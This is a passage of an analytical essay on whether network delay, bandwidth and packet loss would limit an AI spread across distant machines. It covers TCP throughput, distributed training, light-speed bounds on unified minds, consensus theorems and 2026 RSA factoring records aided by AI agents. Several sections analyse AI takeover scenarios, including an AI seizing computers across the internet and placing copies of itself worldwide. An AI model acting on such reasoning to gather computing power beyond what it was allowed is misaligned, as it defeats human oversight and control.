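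Mathis, Semke and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, worked out what this means for speed. Let *p* be the share of packets lost, so that one loss occurs about every 1/*p* packets. The window climbs from *W*/2 to *W*, loses a packet and drops back. The climb takes *W*/2 round trips with an average of ¾*W* packets in each, so the sender gets ⅜*W*² packets through per cycle. Setting this equal to 1/*p* gives *W* = √(8/(3*p*)). If each packet carries *MSS* bytes (the maximum segment size) and a round trip takes time *RTT*, then

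throughput = ¾*W*·*MSS*/*RTT* ≈ 1.22·*MSS* / (*RTT*·√*p*)

With 1,460-byte packets, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1% loss, the formula gives a speed of about 1.4 megabits per second. The formula does not include the link's capacity, so a connection of 100 gigabits per second would be no faster than one of 10 megabits per second. A single connection would reach about 21 megabits per second with the delay and loss that Verizon reports across the Atlantic, and about half a megabit per second on the company's satellite service.

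If anything, the formula overstates throughput. Receivers usually acknowledge every second packet, which lowers the constant from 1.22 to 0.87. In simulations by Mathis and colleagues, the formula fit the results well when loss was below 1%, but at around 10% loss, connections often stalled until a timer ran out. The limit applies to each connection separately, though, so a sender can partly avoid it by opening many connections at once.

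Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues (2016) argued in *BBR Congestion-Based Congestion Control* that packet loss had become a poor sign of congestion, since a brief burst of traffic can overflow a small buffer on a link that is mostly idle. Their method, BBR, instead measures the delivery rate and the round-trip time and sends at the rate the path can carry. On Google's private network between data centres, it was 2 to 25 times faster than CUBIC, an improved loss-based method. Google was measuring its own software, but by 2016 it had moved all TCP traffic on that network to BBR.

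*BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), which specifies BBR's third version, compares it with CUBIC over a 100-millisecond round trip. CUBIC can sustain at most 3 megabits per second at 1% loss, and would need more than 40 seconds between losses to reach 10 gigabits per second. BBR's third version is designed to reach full speed at average losses of up to 1%, and by default it tolerates 2% loss in a round trip when testing for more bandwidth. It can fail badly at higher losses. In the mailing-list thread *Question on the loss threshold* (Ivanov, 2025), a user reported that a simulated loss of 5% made BBR shrink its window to a few packets. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, replied that recent versions should be expected to do this.

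An error-correcting code can let the receiver reconstruct missing packets without asking for a resend, but the sender has to transmit extra data. In the simplest case, it sends two numbers and their sum. If any one of the three is lost, the receiver can calculate it from the other two.

Khalilov, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SDR-RDMA*, compared such codes with resending lost packets between data centres. They also measured losses on a 100-gigabit link between two Swiss sites about 350 km apart. The link lost between one in 10,000 and one in 100 small packets, and sometimes more than 10% of larger ones. Losses on private optical networks can be far lower, down to one packet in 100 million at Microsoft. Packet loss may therefore hardly slow a computation shared between privately linked data centres, but a fast fibre link does not guarantee such low losses.

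They then modelled a link of 3,750 km at 400 gigabits per second. A message of 128 mebibytes leaves the sender in under three milliseconds, but a round trip takes 25 milliseconds, so waiting for one lost packet to be resent takes longer than sending the whole message. When more than one packet in 10,000 was lost, resending made such messages 3 to 10 times slower, and a code avoided most of the delay. For messages above about 32 gibibytes, resending worked better because the resends overlapped with the rest of the transfer, while the code's extra data took up capacity.

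### A model with 100 billion parameters

If each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, a model with 100 billion parameters has a 200 GB gradient. With 1,024 machines, each large enough to hold a full copy of the model, an all-reduce requires each machine to send about twice the size of the gradient, which is 400 GB, or 3.2 trillion bits. This takes 8 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and roughly 9 hours at 100 megabits per second.

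Suppose the computing for each training step takes ten seconds and the run has 100,000 steps. With the fast link, computing and exchange together take 18 seconds a step, and the run finishes in three weeks. With the slow link, it takes about a century. Programmers can start sending parts of the gradient while the machines are still calculating the rest, which would save much of the 8 seconds per step on the fast link, but at most ten seconds of the 9 hours on the slow one.

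When a model does not fit on one machine, two machines can share one copy by splitting every layer between them, which is called tensor parallelism. A layer is one of the stages through which a model passes its input, and the machines have to combine their partial results as they go through the layers. If the model has 100 layers and each requires two exchanges, then each token (a word or piece of a word) requires 200 exchanges, one after another. At 10 microseconds per exchange, the network adds 2 milliseconds per token, or two seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, it adds 10 seconds per token, or nearly three hours for the same answer.

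These messages are small. A message of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, is 20 kilobytes long, and a 100-megabit-per-second line transmits it in 1.6 milliseconds. If every message is this size, all 200 exchanges add about a third of a second of transmission time.

The table compares the two jobs on four networks. The all-reduce uses recursive doubling, the delays are one-way, and computing time is left out.

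| Network | All-reduce of the gradient | One token through the split layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gbit/s, 10 microseconds | 8 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| 400 Gbit/s, 50 milliseconds | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s, 50 milliseconds | 9 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s, 50 milliseconds, 1% loss, one classic TCP connection | 26 days | at least 22 seconds |

Between the first two rows, the delay grows 5,000-fold, which adds one second to the all-reduce but makes the token take 5,000 times as long. Between the second and third rows, the bandwidth falls 4,000-fold, which slows the all-reduce far more than the token. Low bandwidth mainly slows work that moves large amounts of data, such as synchronous training, while high latency mainly slows long chains of small exchanges, such as running one model whose layers span several sites. A company that linked distant data centres with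 enough fibre could bring the all-reduce down to seconds, but the token would still be slow because adding fibre does not shorten the delay.

Packet loss slows both jobs. For the gradient, the main risk is software that slows down after every loss, and BBR could restore most of the speed. Resending the missing packets adds little time to such a long transfer. The token is delayed even if the sender doesn't slow down. The two messages in each exchange fill 28 packets, so at 1% loss about 49 of the 200 exchanges lose at least one packet. If each resend takes another 100 milliseconds, the token takes about 15 seconds instead of 10. Adding one spare packet with an error-correcting code to each message would reduce the number of delayed exchanges to about four.

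Delay, limited bandwidth and packet loss barely slow independent work. Suppose a distant machine receives a one-megabyte task, works on it alone for an hour and returns a one-megabyte result. At 100 megabits per second and 50 milliseconds each way, communication takes about a quarter of a second. With 1% packet loss and classic TCP, it takes about 11 seconds, or 0.3% of the hour. The independent packages of work that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 would run well even on scattered machines with poor connections, provided each package needs nothing from the others until it is finished.

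## How fast can one mind think if its parts are far apart?

Some writers argue that the speed of light sets a general limit on minds, because an agent that needs all of its parts to make a decision cannot decide faster than signals can cross it. This version of the argument applies however clever an AI is, since the AI could rewrite its own software but could not change the speed of light.

### The light-speed bound

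Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that very fast computing has to be small. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so parts of a computer further apart than that cannot affect each other within a nanosecond.

In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathon Sendall (2025) applies the same reasoning to the unity of a mind. Some theories of consciousness hold that a mind is unified only if its parts can influence one another and receive a reply within a certain time, which Sendall calls the coherence window. If a round trip between any two parts takes longer than this, those parts do not form one mind under these theories, even though each still works. Network delay, data loss or low bandwidth can have the same effect as distance. Sendall does not endorse any of these theories, and an AI might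 do excellent research without being unified in this sense.

Let *D* be the greatest distance between two parts, *c* the speed of light, *τ* (tau) the window at human speed, and *k* the number of times faster than a human the mind runs. The round trip takes 2*D*/*c* and has to fit within *τ*/*k*, so

*D* ≤ *cτ*/(2*k*)

The table uses a window of 100 milliseconds, roughly the time a human brain takes to respond to something. Signals in ordinary fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light.

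| Speed of thought | Real length of the window | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance in fibre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | about 10,000 km |
| 1,000 times human | 100 microseconds | 15 km | about 10 km |
| 1 million times human | 100 nanoseconds | 15 m | about 10 m |
| 1 billion times human | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1.5 cm | about 1 cm |

Hanson (2016) also arrives at 15 km in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. Two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within that distance of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

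A mind that thinks at human speed can be at most roughly the size of the Earth. According to *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2010), light takes 67 milliseconds to travel along the surface to the opposite side of the planet, so a round trip takes 134 milliseconds. Sendall's description of the limit as far larger than any system on Earth is therefore not quite true for the shortest time windows.

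### Cannell's essay

Jacob Cannell's 2011 essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers how the speed of light would affect a society of very fast minds. Cannell divides a message's travel time by the time one basic step of thought takes, much as Yudkowsky did with his ratio S. When messages took months to cross a continent, the ratio was above a billion, and languages and cultures diverged. Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the ratio is a few hundred, and Cannell thinks cultures are converging. Minds running at electronic speeds would raise the ratio again.

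At a million times human speed, a mind would live through a year about every 30 seconds. Light would cover only 300 metres per subjective second (a second as the mind experiences it), about the speed of an airliner. Real-time conversation would be possible only within one building. A message to a distant website would take a day or two, and a delay of 200 milliseconds would last 2.3 subjective days. A link that carries a gigabyte per second would seem as slow as an old modem.

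Cannell concluded that the core of a mind running at a billion times human speed would have to fit inside a desktop computer. He wrote that at that speed light would travel 300 cm per subjective second and 3 cm per tick of a 100-gigahertz clock, but the correct distances are 30 cm and 3 mm. He also estimated that sending a mind of 10^14 bytes over all the transatlantic fibre in place in 2011 would take ten seconds, or hundreds of thousands of subjective years. At the 8 terabits per second he cites, it would actually take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years.

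Using the correct speed of light strengthens his point about size. A signal would take more than a subjective second to cross a computer case 40 cm long. The mind would have to be about the size of a sugar cube to respond as quickly, relative to its own speed, as a brain does.

Cannell's assumptions about the speed of thought are less well supported. He takes the basic step to be one millisecond, about the shortest gap between a neuron's signals. But he also notes that people need at least 150 milliseconds to react and make only three or four eye movements a second. If a step of thought takes 300 milliseconds, his ratio for a mind sped up a million-fold drops from about 200 million to less than a million.

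He gets the million-fold speed-up by assuming that electronic hardware could do one second's worth of human thinking in a thousand clock cycles, at a billion cycles a second. That would require a machine built like a brain, with all of its artificial neurons working at once, and current AI models don't work that way. In the earlier example of a model split between neighbouring machines, the network alone added 2 milliseconds per token, which would limit the model to 500 tokens a second however fast its chips were. That is around 150 times as fast as people talk, although talking speed may be a poor measure of thinking speed.

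Cannell assumed that AI would become enormously fast and concluded that the world would splinter. He thought that at a billion times human speed, a singleton (a single agent in control of the whole world) or a global government would be unlikely or impossible. One commenter objected that this assumes a lot about how much a singleton would need to communicate.

### Takahashi's constraint on locality

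Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, connected the light-speed limit directly to an intelligence explosion. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023, translated from a 2018 paper) lists six constraints that could determine whether one AI comes to dominate the world. One is locality, which means that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond. Its sensors can be far away without slowing its thinking, but it will learn of distant events late.

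An agent could try to get around communication delays by placing copies of itself around the world in advance. Each copy could respond to local events immediately, relying on predictions of how the situation will change. Takahashi thinks this helps only partly, because the copies still have to share information to make decisions together. The CAP and FLP theorems of distributed computing limit how quickly they can be sure of agreeing. He concludes that an agent, or a group of communicating agents, can use only a limited amount of computing power within a given response time.

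That maximum rises steeply with the time available. If an agent has to hear back within time *t*, it can consult only machines within *ct*/2. On the Earth's surface, the area within that distance grows roughly with the square of *t*, so an agent that can wait ten times as long can consult about a hundred times as many machines, if they are evenly spread. Takahashi also accepts that copies can often avoid the problems of reaching agreement if they have enough time to recover from failures.

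He distinguishes between two ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage. In an "outward" intelligence explosion, it takes control of most of the world's computing resources, and in an "inward" one, it keeps improving its own hardware. He names locality as an obstacle to the outward explosion. It would limit an AI that took over computers across the internet, as Yudkowsky imagined, but would have little effect on one that stayed in one building.

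### Electronic trading

A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* noted that financial markets already work under this constraint. Trading programs act so quickly that they cannot usefully communicate with equally fast programs more than a few kilometres away.

Light takes 3,940 microseconds to travel between the exchanges in New Jersey and Chicago, while fast traders execute orders in less than 10 microseconds, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026). A program in Chicago could act almost 400 times before news of its first action reached New Jersey. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) cites data showing that firms on the London Stock Exchange race to respond to the same public signal about once a minute for each large stock. These races typically last five to ten microseconds, during which light travels at most 3 km.

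Traders have worked hard to reduce the delay. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) documented at least 15 private microwave networks between the Chicago and New York areas, with estimated delays of 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds, against a physical minimum of 3.93. Hollow fibre, in which light travels faster than through glass, has 31% less delay than glass fibre. On a 40 km link this saves 124 microseconds per round trip, which is enough to justify its use in trading, according to *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026).

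No network can get below the minimum delay, so many firms keep computers beside the exchanges. Wissner-Gross and Freer show that machines at two exchanges could imitate any prearranged strategy of a coordinator between them. However, the exchanges would want proof that the trades at the two ends balance. A trader could provide it by publishing the whole plan in advance, but could not then adapt the plan to local events. Copies of an AI that relied on predictions would have a similar problem when something unexpected happened.

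Trading is an unusually hard case because a decision that comes a few microseconds late may be worthless. *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (2024) describes the general situation, in which several parties observe different things and must act before they can share what they saw, even though the value of their decisions depends on the combination. Research rarely has such tight deadlines, since a better chip design is just as useful if it arrives 100 milliseconds later.

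### A mind at 1,000 times human speed

Suppose an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and its two halves are on different continents, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds between them. Each exchange then takes 100 seconds of the AI's subjective time. This delay would make it impractical for the halves to trade short messages constantly, but would hardly affect work that only needs occasional long messages.

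Let *w* be the amount of subjective time the AI can think before it needs an answer from its other half, and let *r* be the round trip in real time. Each cycle consists of *w*/*k* of thinking and *r* of waiting, so

effective speed = *w* / (*w*/*k* + *r*)

| Subjective time between exchanges | Effective speed (human = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| 1 second | 10 |
| 1 minute | 375 |
| 1 hour | 973 |
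| 1 day | 999 |

If the halves must exchange messages every tenth of a subjective second, the AI thinks for 0.1 milliseconds and then waits for 100, so it ends up no faster than a human. Faster chips would not help, because the effective speed can never exceed *w*/*r*, the subjective time between exchanges divided by the wait, which here is 1. With one exchange per subjective hour, the AI keeps 97% of its speed, and faster chips could eventually bring it close to 36,000 times human speed.

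The table assumes that the AI does nothing while it waits. If each half has other problems to work on, the AI can do as much thinking per day as it would with no delay, although any question that involves both halves still takes at least 100 subjective seconds to settle. Distance limits how quickly an AI can respond, but how much it can think depends on how many machines it has and whether it can find enough separate work for them. Some problems offer very little separate work. Sandberg's example is calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, where each step depends on the one before.

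A 30-day takeoff has time for about 26 million consecutive round trips of 100 milliseconds each, more than most research projects would ever need. But if a model's layers were split across an ocean, the 10-second delay per token calculated earlier would limit a single chain of reasoning to about 260,000 tokens in the month, roughly the length of two novels.

### Staying small, slowing down and keeping copies

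An AI can avoid long delays by keeping its parts close together. At 1,000 times human speed, they can be 10 km apart by fibre, which is enough for a large campus of data centres. At a million times human speed, the limit is 10 metres, and heat becomes a serious problem. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated brain rises in proportion to its speed. If power use rises the same way, then to run ten times faster, a mind that already fills the largest space it can would need ten times the power in a thousandth of the volume.

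In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson quotes the futurist Keith Henson, who imagined communities of 28 million emulated minds running at a million times human speed. The minds in each community would be within 300 metres of one another, deep in the ocean for cooling. Hanson replied that few minds could afford to run so fast. He also doubted that communication delay would break up societies, since human cultures have held together even when messages took weeks.

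Several of Cannell's commenters suggested that a fast mind could slow down or sleep while it waited. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) makes the same point about digital minds on long journeys, which could hibernate so that arrival seemed instant. Slowing down uses less computing and makes the wait feel shorter, but the answer arrives no sooner. A takeoff happens in calendar time, so stating a delay in subjective time can also make it sound worse than it is. Cannell's billion-fold mind would need 3,200 subjective years to cross the Atlantic, which is less than two minutes of calendar time.

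Cannell suggested that a fast mind could keep a local copy of most of the internet. This works well for textbooks and software libraries, which change slowly, but the copy would lack anything another site had just discovered. If the other sites also think 1,000 times as fast as humans, a copy that is one hour old is missing almost six weeks of their work.

### Minds the size of a solar system

In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical AIs made of swarms of machines that collect energy around a star or a giant black hole. Signals would take around ten minutes to cross a swarm around a star like the Sun, and days to years around a giant black hole. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* that whether such a swarm is one mind or a loose federation might depend more on delay than on energy. A compact swarm could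 think together faster but would collect less power.

The participants expected a Dyson Mind to do most of its work locally and combine results rarely. It might have several "rates of cognition", with fast local processes, slower regional coordinators, and a global level that pursues long-term goals. For very large amounts of data, physically moving storage devices could be more efficient than transmitting by radio or laser.

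Curtis and colleagues suggest that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, provided its design can adapt to longer delays. This fits Sendall's condition if the coherence window can lengthen as the mind grows, in which case a larger mind would have slower unified thoughts. The workshop produced ideas rather than tested designs, but the same arrangement would be much easier for an AI spread across the Earth, because its global level would wait only a few tenths of a second for a reply from the other side of the planet.

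## Could an AI rewrite itself to tolerate a slow and unreliable network?

In 2001 Yudkowsky replied to Rogers that an AI could replace any component that ran badly over the internet. His argument is stronger if the AI doesn't have to carry out a particular computation to improve itself, and there may be many ways to produce a better AI. An AI that understood its own design could estimate how much data each method would send between machines and choose one that the available network could support. If a step needed a fast network, the AI could run that step on one cluster and distribute the rest.

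*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives some reasons to take this possibility seriously in its reply to a related objection from the writer Ramez Naam. Naam argued that designing a mind probably becomes disproportionately harder as the mind becomes cleverer, so self-improvement would peter out. The essay replies that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. A program can often avoid the difficulty by accepting an approximate answer, a small chance of error or a narrower range of inputs, or by changing the problem. For example, finding the shortest tour of many cities is intractable in the worst case, but by 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, a proof that an exact computation requires heavy communication does not apply to a rougher computation that would do the job as well.

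### The price of tolerance

Engineers already have many techniques for working over bad networks. Each one replaces waiting with extra computation or with older information.

The simplest way for an AI to tolerate a slow network is to give each machine a larger piece of work, so that exchanges take up less of its time. But a machine can't use the others' results until it finishes its own piece, and it may complete a task that another machine's result has already made pointless. Local-update training applies the same approach to AI models.

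Asynchronous machines don't wait for each other. Each fetches the latest shared result, works out a correction and sends it in. With 100 equally fast machines, about 99 other corrections arrive while a machine prepares its own, so every correction is based on a version that is already out of date by the time it arrives. Small corrections usually still help, but large ones can overshoot. Programmers therefore often make the corrections smaller, and then need more of them.

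Machines that disappear are a separate problem. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks has a 10% chance of vanishing with its machine. Reissuing the missing tasks takes only about 11% more computing, but it needs around four rounds, because about 100 tasks go missing in the first round, 10 in the second and one in the third. Having three machines do every task from the start is faster, since on average only one task is lost in the first round, but it triples the computing. Replication also helps when a machine might return a wrong answer, because the AI can compare the copies' answers.

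Long tasks need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work so far. The best interval between saves balances the time spent saving against the work that must be redone after a failure. In 1974 John Young showed that this interval is roughly √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes a minute and a group of machines has one failure a day, the group should save every 54 minutes, and it will lose about 4% of its time to saving and redoing work. Ten thousand home computers that each go offline once a day would produce a failure about every nine seconds. If each failure sent the whole group back to its last save, the group would almost never complete a one-minute save. Work spread across such machines therefore has to be divided into tasks that can restart individually.

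Error-correcting codes can protect computations as well as messages. Ten machines might each multiply one part of a large matrix while two more multiply mixtures of the parts, chosen so that any ten of the twelve answers are enough to compute the full result. This takes 20% more computing, whereas running every part twice takes 100% more and still fails if both copies of one part are lost. The method requires the operation to be linear, as matrix multiplication is, but neural networks also contain nonlinear steps.

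Finally, a machine can recompute something instead of waiting for another machine to send it. Suppose a weather simulation divides a map into squares of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, one square per machine, and each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Normally the machines must exchange their borders after every step. If each machine also keeps a copy of the 50 rows of cells surrounding its square, it can take 50 steps between exchanges, but it does about 10% more computation. With 500 surrounding rows it can take 500 steps, but it does 2.3 times the original computation. This reduces the delay from latency but hardly reduces the bandwidth needed, because the machines still send about as much data in total.

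### Steps that have to happen in order

None of these techniques shortens a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Computer scientists describe a computation by its work *W*, the total number of steps, and its span *S*, which is another name for serial depth. On *P* processors, it takes at least *W*/*P* steps and at least *S* steps. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a good schedule comes close to this:

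time ≤ (*W* − *S*)/*P* + *S*

The proof sorts the steps into *S* levels, so that the steps in each level depend only on steps in earlier levels. A level with *w* steps takes *w*/*P* rounds, rounded up, which is at most (*w* − 1)/*P* + 1. Adding this up over all the levels gives the bound.

Adding a million numbers to a running total one at a time has a span of 999,999, and more processors don't help. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same amount of work but has a span of only 20, so a thousand processors can finish in at most 1,020 steps. Rewriting can therefore greatly reduce span when a more parallel method exists.

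Brent's bound leaves out the time machines spend communicating. An AI could avoid network delays in the longest chain of dependent steps by running it all on one machine, but then other machines could not make it finish sooner.

Most computer scientists think some problems have no flatter method. They call a problem efficiently parallel if processors working together can solve it in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of its size, and the number of processors needed grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Some problems that one processor can solve in reasonable time do not seem to be efficiently parallel. One is working out a circuit's output from its wiring and inputs, when each component may depend on the one before. If anyone found a fast parallel method for this problem, every problem that one processor can solve in reasonable time would have one. Nobody has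 proved that no such method exists.

This matters for AI models that reason step by step. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it performs only a small number of sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that an idealised transformer can solve much harder problems if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. If the conjecture is true, some long chains of reasoning have no short equivalent, however many machines share the work.

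However, the conjecture about parallel computing is weaker than a law of physics and could be refuted. Computer scientists commonly assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case, until Anthropic and others refuted it with computer-checked proofs in October 2026. Less than 24 hours later, Rousseau (2026) used the same method in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* to prove a new result about factoring. Even if the parallel computing conjecture is refuted, a fast parallel method might need impractically many processors. Conversely, a problem without a fast method in this strict sense might still run a thousand times faster on many machines.

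### How much the machines have to say to each other

Some limits on communication are proven. Suppose two sites each hold a file of a trillion bits and must check whether the files are identical. Andrew Yao showed in 1979 that any method that is always right must, in the worst case, send about as many bits as the file contains. But if a one-in-a-billion chance of error is acceptable, the sites can compare short random fingerprints of the files using only a few hundred bits. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes this kind of workaround.

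An AI can't always rewrite itself to need much less communication. Suppose two sites have each run a different test on a large share of a trillion possible designs, and the AI needs to know whether any design passed both. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that even methods that allow errors must send a number of bits proportional to the number of possible designs. At 100 megabits per second, a trillion bits take nearly three hours. The AI could avoid this by having the same site run both tests on each design. Planning its work in advance would give it many such options, but it would have to know which comparisons it was going to need.

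### What the FLP and CAP theorems forbid

Machines that share work sometimes have to agree on something, such as which of two new designs to adopt. Takahashi mentioned two theorems that limit how they can agree, and both are easy to overstate.

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved the first, known as FLP, in 1985. It assumes that messages eventually arrive but may take any length of time, that the machines have no clocks to rely on, and that one machine may stop without warning. A method for reaching agreement should ensure that no two machines decide differently, that either option can be chosen, and that every working machine eventually decides. FLP shows that if a method uses no randomness and always satisfies the first two conditions, there is a sequence of events in which the machines never decide.

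The other machines can't tell whether a machine has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for its message, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, they may miss a message that would have changed the outcome. The proof shows that an unlucky order of message deliveries can leave both possible decisions open indefinitely.

FLP doesn't rule out a method that nearly always reaches agreement quickly. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or described one in which undecided machines flip coins, so that they eventually decide with probability one, whatever order messages arrive in. If each round has an even chance of producing a decision, the chance of still being undecided after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

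Another solution is to assume that the network works well some of the time. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that agreement is possible if delays eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows when that will start. Paxos, a method that many large databases use, relies on a similar assumption. A decision needs the support of a majority, so five machines can continue when two stop responding. When the network is working badly, the machines may stall, but they never adopt conflicting decisions. When it is working well, a decision typically takes one or two round trips to a majority, which is a few tenths of a second between continents. That would be far too slow for every step of a calculation but fast enough for choosing next week's experiments.

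The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, states that no design for shared data can guarantee both consistency and availability while messages may go missing. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. If the connection between two sites fails and someone updates a record at the first, the second still has the old version. When someone asks the second site for that record, it can give the old version, which breaks consistency, or wait, which breaks availability.

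When the connection works, a system can have both consistency and availability, although it still has to wait for messages to arrive. Designers can also settle for weaker consistency. Programmers often edit separate copies of the same code for days and merge them later, occasionally having to sort out conflicting changes. Rogers's claim that a distributed system can have only two of scalability, integrity and stability resembles CAP, but CAP doesn't limit the number of machines, so it gives much less support to his conclusion that an AI on a loose network would have little room to grow.

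### Factoring large numbers

Factoring is a useful test case because people have run it on scattered machines for thirty years. The task is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. RSA encryption relies on this being hard, and in 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers as a challenge to factor.

The trick is to find two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. For example, if *N* is 1,649, dividing 41² by *N* leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Subtracting 80 from 114 gives 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

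The number field sieve, the fastest practical method for large numbers, does this with more elaborate arithmetic. First it searches for billions of "relations", which correspond to 41² and 43² in the example. This step is called sieving. Then it solves a linear algebra problem with an enormous matrix to find which relations to multiply together so that every prime factor appears an even number of times.

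Sieving is easy to split among many machines. Each machine receives a range to search, works alone and returns whatever it finds. If one disappears, another can take its range or the organisers can search elsewhere, because they need enough relations, not particular ones. Relations are quick to check, so a faulty machine can do little harm and the work need not be replicated. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports sieving on "a great variety of workstations". *Integer Factoring Records* credits NFS@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, with factoring a 320-digit number of a special, easier form in 2012. For RSA-250, a 250-digit number, the work took a few months on tens of thousands of machines worldwide, according to the announcement in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

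The matrix step is harder to run over a slow network. For RSA-260, which was factored in September 2026, the matrix had about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries. The usual approach, which Douglas Wiedemann published in 1986, multiplies the matrix by a vector, multiplies the matrix by the result, and so on. Processors can handle 64 such vectors at once, which leaves roughly 31 million multiplications to do one after another. If the rows are spread over many machines, each machine needs the latest vectors, about 5 gigabytes, before it can continue. At 400 gigabits per second, sending them takes a tenth of a second each time, or 37 days in all. At 100 megabits per second, it takes seven minutes each time, or about 400 years in all. A layout in which each machine needs only some of the data might cut this tenfold, to about 40 years.

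Don Coppersmith's block Wiedemann method, from the 1990s, removes part of this difficulty by letting several sites work on separate groups of vectors without communicating. With eight sites, each does about 3.8 million multiplications instead of 31 million. Each site needs its own copy of the matrix, some 400 gigabytes, but then sends only about 10 gigabytes of results before the final stage. The team that factored the 768-bit number RSA-768 in 2009 used clusters in France, Japan and Switzerland in this way. However, one site has to combine the results partway through, and that job grows with the number of groups. The machines within each site also still exchange gigabytes at every step, so the method lets several clusters share the work but doesn't make it practical on scattered machines. Eight groups of home computers would need about 50 years.

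*RSA-240 Factored* (2019) and *RSA-250 Factored* give the computing time for each stage, which indicates how much this matters overall. For RSA-260, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a technical account on 9 September 2026. kjfriedo summarised it in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech site Root.cz.

| Number | Sieving | Matrix | Matrix as a share of the two | Source |
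| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-240 (795 bits) | 800 core-years | 100 core-years | 11% | *RSA-240 Factored* |
| RSA-250 (829 bits) | 2,450 core-years | 250 core-years | 9% | *RSA-250 Factored* |
| RSA-260 (862 bits) | 3,813 GPU-days | 467 GPU-days | 11% | kjfriedo |

Suppose a group does everything on one cluster and then gains unlimited scattered machines. These can take over the sieving, but the cluster still has to solve the matrix, so the group finishes at most about ten times sooner. It can improve on this limit slightly by sieving for longer than necessary, since having more relations to choose from allows a smaller matrix. The extra computation on the scattered machines reduces the communication needed within the cluster, but only by a limited amount.

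### What the AI agents did in September 2026

Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. He used the number field sieve and CADO-NFS, the same open-source program as the 2019 and 2020 teams. Cognition's AI coding agents, Devin, helped to write and optimise a version of the program for GPUs (the graphics chips that also run most AI), tune its settings and organise the computation. According to kjfriedo, the main computation took about two weeks and $414,000 worth of computing, and Lu estimated that the new version cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods.

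The job itself was harder than the previous record. Valenta, Cohney and colleagues, in *Factoring as a Service*, give the running time of the number field sieve as roughly exp(1.923·(log *N*)^(1/3)·(log log *N*)^(2/3)), which makes RSA-260 about 2.6 times as costly as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, put it at roughly three times in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

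Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits Claude, the company's AI, and gives the two factors but not the method. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reports that Weis ran the job on idle GPUs. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that tracks such records, attributes both results and the factoring of RSA-270 to faster engineering of the existing method.

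These records support Yudkowsky's side on one point. In a short time, AI agents adapted a large program to hardware it was not designed for and put spare capacity to use. These skills would be useful to an AI looking for computing power. But people had divided the sieve into independent pieces decades earlier. The agents made each piece faster and moved the linear algebra to GPUs. There is no sign that they found a way to solve the matrix on poorly connected machines.

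### Can AI invent a new division of the work?

AI can now also find new methods, which is harder than adapting known ones. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also improved code used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%.

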